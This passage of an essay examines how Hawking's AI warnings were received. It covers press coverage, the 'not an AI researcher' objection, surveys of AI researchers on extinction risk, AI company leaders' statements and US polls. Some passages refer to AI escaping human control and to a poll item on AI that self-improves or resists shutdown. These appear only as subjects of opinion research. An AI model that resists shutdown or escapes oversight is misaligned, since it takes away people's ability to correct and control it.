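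They measured the exponent 2,299 times and got an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one half, using the same amount of data, and got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062. Limited data therefore explain the shortfall from one half and nearly all of the spread. This is strong evidence that a single exponent holds on this exchange, but it does not show that other markets behave the same way.

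The same data refuted a theory that physicists and the economist Xavier Gabaix had used to explain the cubic law. The theory says that the chance of an order larger than Q falls as 1/Q^1.5, and that an order has to be larger than x² to move the price by more than x. The chance of a price move larger than x therefore falls as 1/(x²)^1.5, which is 1/x³. The theory also predicted that stocks with a different distribution of order sizes would have a different impact exponent, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship. They succeeded without becoming economists, but they knew the earlier work on their question and had data good enough to answer it.

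### Remembered cases are a biased sample

As with the physicists who joined AI companies, a few famous cases cannot show how often physicists succeed in other fields. We remember Delbrück because he won a Nobel Prize and Hoyle because he disputed the authenticity of a famous fossil. Scientists also help choose which stories survive, as the historians of molecular biology suspected.

A study of published papers avoids some of this bias because it includes the forgotten ones. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that when researchers stayed close to their usual subject, 7.4% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. For the largest changes of subject, the figure was 2.2%. The gap appeared in almost all sciences and persisted regardless of career stage and collaborations, which is a reason not to expect too much from simply adding collaborators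 from the new field. But the study was not limited to physicists, and citations measure attention rather than correctness. A researcher's first paper in a new field also counts as a large change, while papers written after years of retraining may not.

Lists of physicists who moved into other fields probably understate how well retraining works, because people who retrain thoroughly tend to disappear from them. Jan Tinbergen, for example, took his doctorate in physics and shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, but is now known simply as an economist.

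## How AI researchers and the public received the physicists

When the astronomer Fred Hoyle claimed that the Archaeopteryx fossil was a forgery, palaeontologists responded by examining it under a microscope. AI researchers had nothing comparable to examine when Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 about machines that did not yet exist. Some objected to his reasoning, but many replied only that he did not work in their field.

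### Hawking in the press

Hawking's first warning seems to have drawn less attention than his second. After he and his co-authors published their article in the Independent in May 2014, "Nobody seemed too concerned", according to BioEdge's *What’s the big deal with artificial intelligence?* In December he told the BBC much the same thing in a sentence, and within days journalists were calling experts across Europe for AFP's *Hawking's fears stir debate* (2014). A short quotation about the end of the human race is easier to report than an article that also discusses weapons, jobs and research institutes.

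Experts disagreed about the warning. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, called it "over the top" and said no data supported it. Tony Cohn of Leeds University did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Bostrom thought the risk was real but not immediate. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist in Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out, because she had been saying the same thing for years.

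Other observers at the time also thought the speakers' fame mattered, though not only Hawking's. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the media's interest to Hawking, Musk and a new book by Bostrom. The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* called the fear "hardly new" but said it carried more weight coming from a renowned cosmologist, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and Microsoft founder Bill Gates.

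### The complaint about standing

Early in 2015 Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* asked why anyone should be convinced by famous outsiders when the people who knew AI best were not worried. That March the magazine added, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, that even Musk and Hawking did not necessarily have a solid understanding of the research. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, complained that most people who asked how to stop a superintelligence from removing its safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) put his remark alongside similar ones from Etzioni and Ng. The tone was not always hostile; *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, by an AI expert, sounded almost apologetic about contradicting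 "a much-loved genius".

Critics were still making this complaint in 2017. In an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks said that what Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees had in common was that "they don't work in AI themselves". According to The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo went further, writing that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had no formal training in the field.

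Brooks was right about Hawking and Rees, but Calo's generalisation was wrong, and by his own standard Calo, a law professor, was poorly qualified to make it. Two years earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had listed many counterexamples in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

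Alexander's list was less uniform than it looked, because it included people who expected superintelligence soon as well as people who feared it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was on the list, welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. The list also included Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, although his university had presented him, in *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*, as one of many academics less pessimistic than Hawking. His inclusion and the university's description were both defensible, because the publisher's summary of his forthcoming book described superintelligence as both a threat and an opportunity.

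Alexander also recalled that the objection had changed. When he became interested in the subject in about 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Once Hawking, Gates and Musk had spoken, people said that no real experts believed in it. This account relies on his memory, but the articles he quoted do make the second objection.

Popular Science had also quoted Bengio, who worried in 2015 that "fear-mongering" might drive away investors and students, and that people who believed the claims might attack researchers. In March 2026 he, Tegmark and Aguirre endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers who trusted Bengio over Hawking in 2015 because he was the expert were relying on an opinion he later gave up.

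### The Luddite Award and a recycled quotation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an award each year for the worst anti-technology idea. In January 2016, it announced that "alarmists" about AI had won with 27% of a public vote, and its president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking (ITIF, 2016). The other nine nominees included states that had banned red-light cameras and a governor who had vetoed radio chips in driving licences. Anyone could vote, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

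Atkinson said that neither man was personally a Luddite, but that stories of doom would erode support for AI research by frightening politicians and the public. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb". Atkinson's prediction has not come true so far. The industry has grown enormously since then, and public worry has grown too.

On 1 May 2023, five years after Hawking's death, the New York Post ran a story saying he had warned that AI could mean the end of the human race. Snopes (2023) confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but he had said it more than eight years earlier. By May 2023 ChatGPT was famous, Tegmark's institute had published its letter, and Hinton was leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Since the quotation was old, the public's interest in AI must in this case have revived it rather than resulted from it.

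### What surveys of AI researchers found

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

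Hawking's claim that AI *could* end humanity was therefore well within the range of opinion among these researchers. Tegmark's 90% estimate was not typical, even allowing that it was for the chance of losing control of AI if it went unregulated.

About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly one in seven replied. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined because he thought the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Grace has defended the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, attributing some of the criticism to misunderstandings.

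In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The team published the survey in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

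O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a correction to the attention that extinction gets in the media. The correction is useful, but the number is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 10.6% named even the most common worry, malicious use. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with what Hawking feared. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Researchers were much more optimistic than the public about AI as a whole. Only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of people in a separate British survey.

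The sceptical physicists also had support among AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Carroll and Deutsch had expressed similar doubts about chatbots in 2023.

More recent evidence suggests growing concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research, the first step in Hawking's scenario, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which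 more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That figure combines support for two quite different policies, and the earlier surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't calculate how far opinion has moved.

### The heads of AI companies

LeCun and Ng, two of the best-known critics of the warnings, both worked for technology companies in 2015. But the founders of DeepMind, also a technology company, had been worried for years. One of them, Legg, wrote in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and when the founders sold the company to Google, they made an AI ethics board one of their conditions. The sale was in January 2014, about three months before Hawking's first article, so their concern did not come from him.

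In May 2023, two months after the letter from Tegmark's institute, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. By February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was warning that a race would make AI harder to keep safe and that rules only work when most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace but were doubtful about an international agreement, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

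That autumn company leaders openly asked for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In November, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

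The company leaders now agree with Hawking that the danger is serious, but they want much weaker restrictions than Tegmark's prohibition. Their companies would be subject to any new rules and might benefit if the rules kept out competitors, so the leaders have a stake in what they support. They are also not clearly separate from the physicists, since Amodei studied physics.

### What the public told pollsters

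The table lists several polls of Americans on AI and human survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the first two, and Kestin and Soares cite the next two. The others come from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders's report on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

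| Date | Pollster or sponsor | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Americans | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% yes |
| 2023 | YouGov | Poll respondents | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| July 2023 | YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agree |
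| 2024 | Harvard Undergraduate Association | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same sentence | About 40% agree |
| February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Americans | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
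| October 2026 | AP-NORC | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Concern has probably grown, but the rise from 43% to 73% in three years is not a reliable measure of growing fear of extinction. Two polls from 2023 differ by 18 points, probably because "risks to humanity" covers much more than extinction. The choice of respondents also matters, since responses to the sentence about a global priority differed by 30 points between American voters and Harvard students. To measure the change, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question each time.

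The Future of Life Institute's poll needs the most careful reading, because the institute was campaigning for the principles it tested. Its main question offered two visions. In the first, people stay in charge of AI, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI moves fast and markets decide what works. Eighty per cent chose the first and 10% the second. A voter who cared only about children's privacy would have had to choose the first, so the result shows broad support for regulation but not which rules people want.

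On another item, 76% agreed that AI must not be designed to copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everyone objects to AI controlling such weapons, so we can't tell how many also object to self-improvement. The question about superintelligence was clearer, but it mentioned the conditions for lifting the ban and none of the downsides Ball described. The institute did publish its method. It surveyed people online over two days, weighted the sample to match the electorate, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist. The margin of error was 4.7 points. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have had the same margin, so the weighting probably reduced precision considerably.

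Polls by organisations with less at stake support the general finding. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Quinnipiac found that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to a ban.

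### Did the physicists change anyone's mind?

These polls cannot show what effect Hawking had in 2014, since the earliest dates from 2023. People also had other reasons to start thinking about AI. In early 2015 the University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) suggested that the public had noticed AI because phones and other products could now understand speech, translate and recognise pictures. Hinton said in 2023 that he was worried because chatbots like GPT-4 were on course to be much smarter than he had expected. Reports on the September 2026 polls attributed the public's fear to AI companies rather than physicists. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also mentioned warnings from industry figures.

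It is more plausible that Hawking drew attention to the dangers of AI than that he changed opinions about them. According to Alexander, people stopped dismissing the danger as a crackpot idea after Hawking and other famous people spoke about it, even if they then found a different objection. AI researchers also spent much of 2015 answering him.

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence and then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department. They surveyed the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised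 them.

This is better evidence of influence than a poll, because the same people answered the same question an hour or so apart. But the study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to come. Some may have wanted to agree with the speaker, who helped run the study. Attendees rated their own expertise only after the talk, so the talk might have changed how much they thought they knew. Since everybody heard the same speaker, the study cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it.

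Researchers could test whether a physicist's fame matters by showing the same warning to thousands of people chosen at random, telling some that Hawking wrote it, others that an AI researcher did, and the rest nothing about the author. If the people told it was Hawking's became more worried than those told nothing, the difference would be due to his name. Asking everyone again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

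Influence on governments is harder to test because there are few governments and no comparison group. After the two public statements of 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts this sequence but cautions that concern does not necessarily change policy. ChatGPT had become famous only months before the first statement, so ministers might have acted without either statement. Internal memos and early drafts of the declaration would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that officials had copied phrases from the statements or invited their organisers to advise.

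Tegmark and Aguirre were probably more influential than Hawking, because they built an organisation. DeepMind's founders signed one of its early petitions, and Musk gave $10 million through it in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. That money allowed some AI researchers to work on safety, whether or not a physicist had persuaded them that the danger was real.
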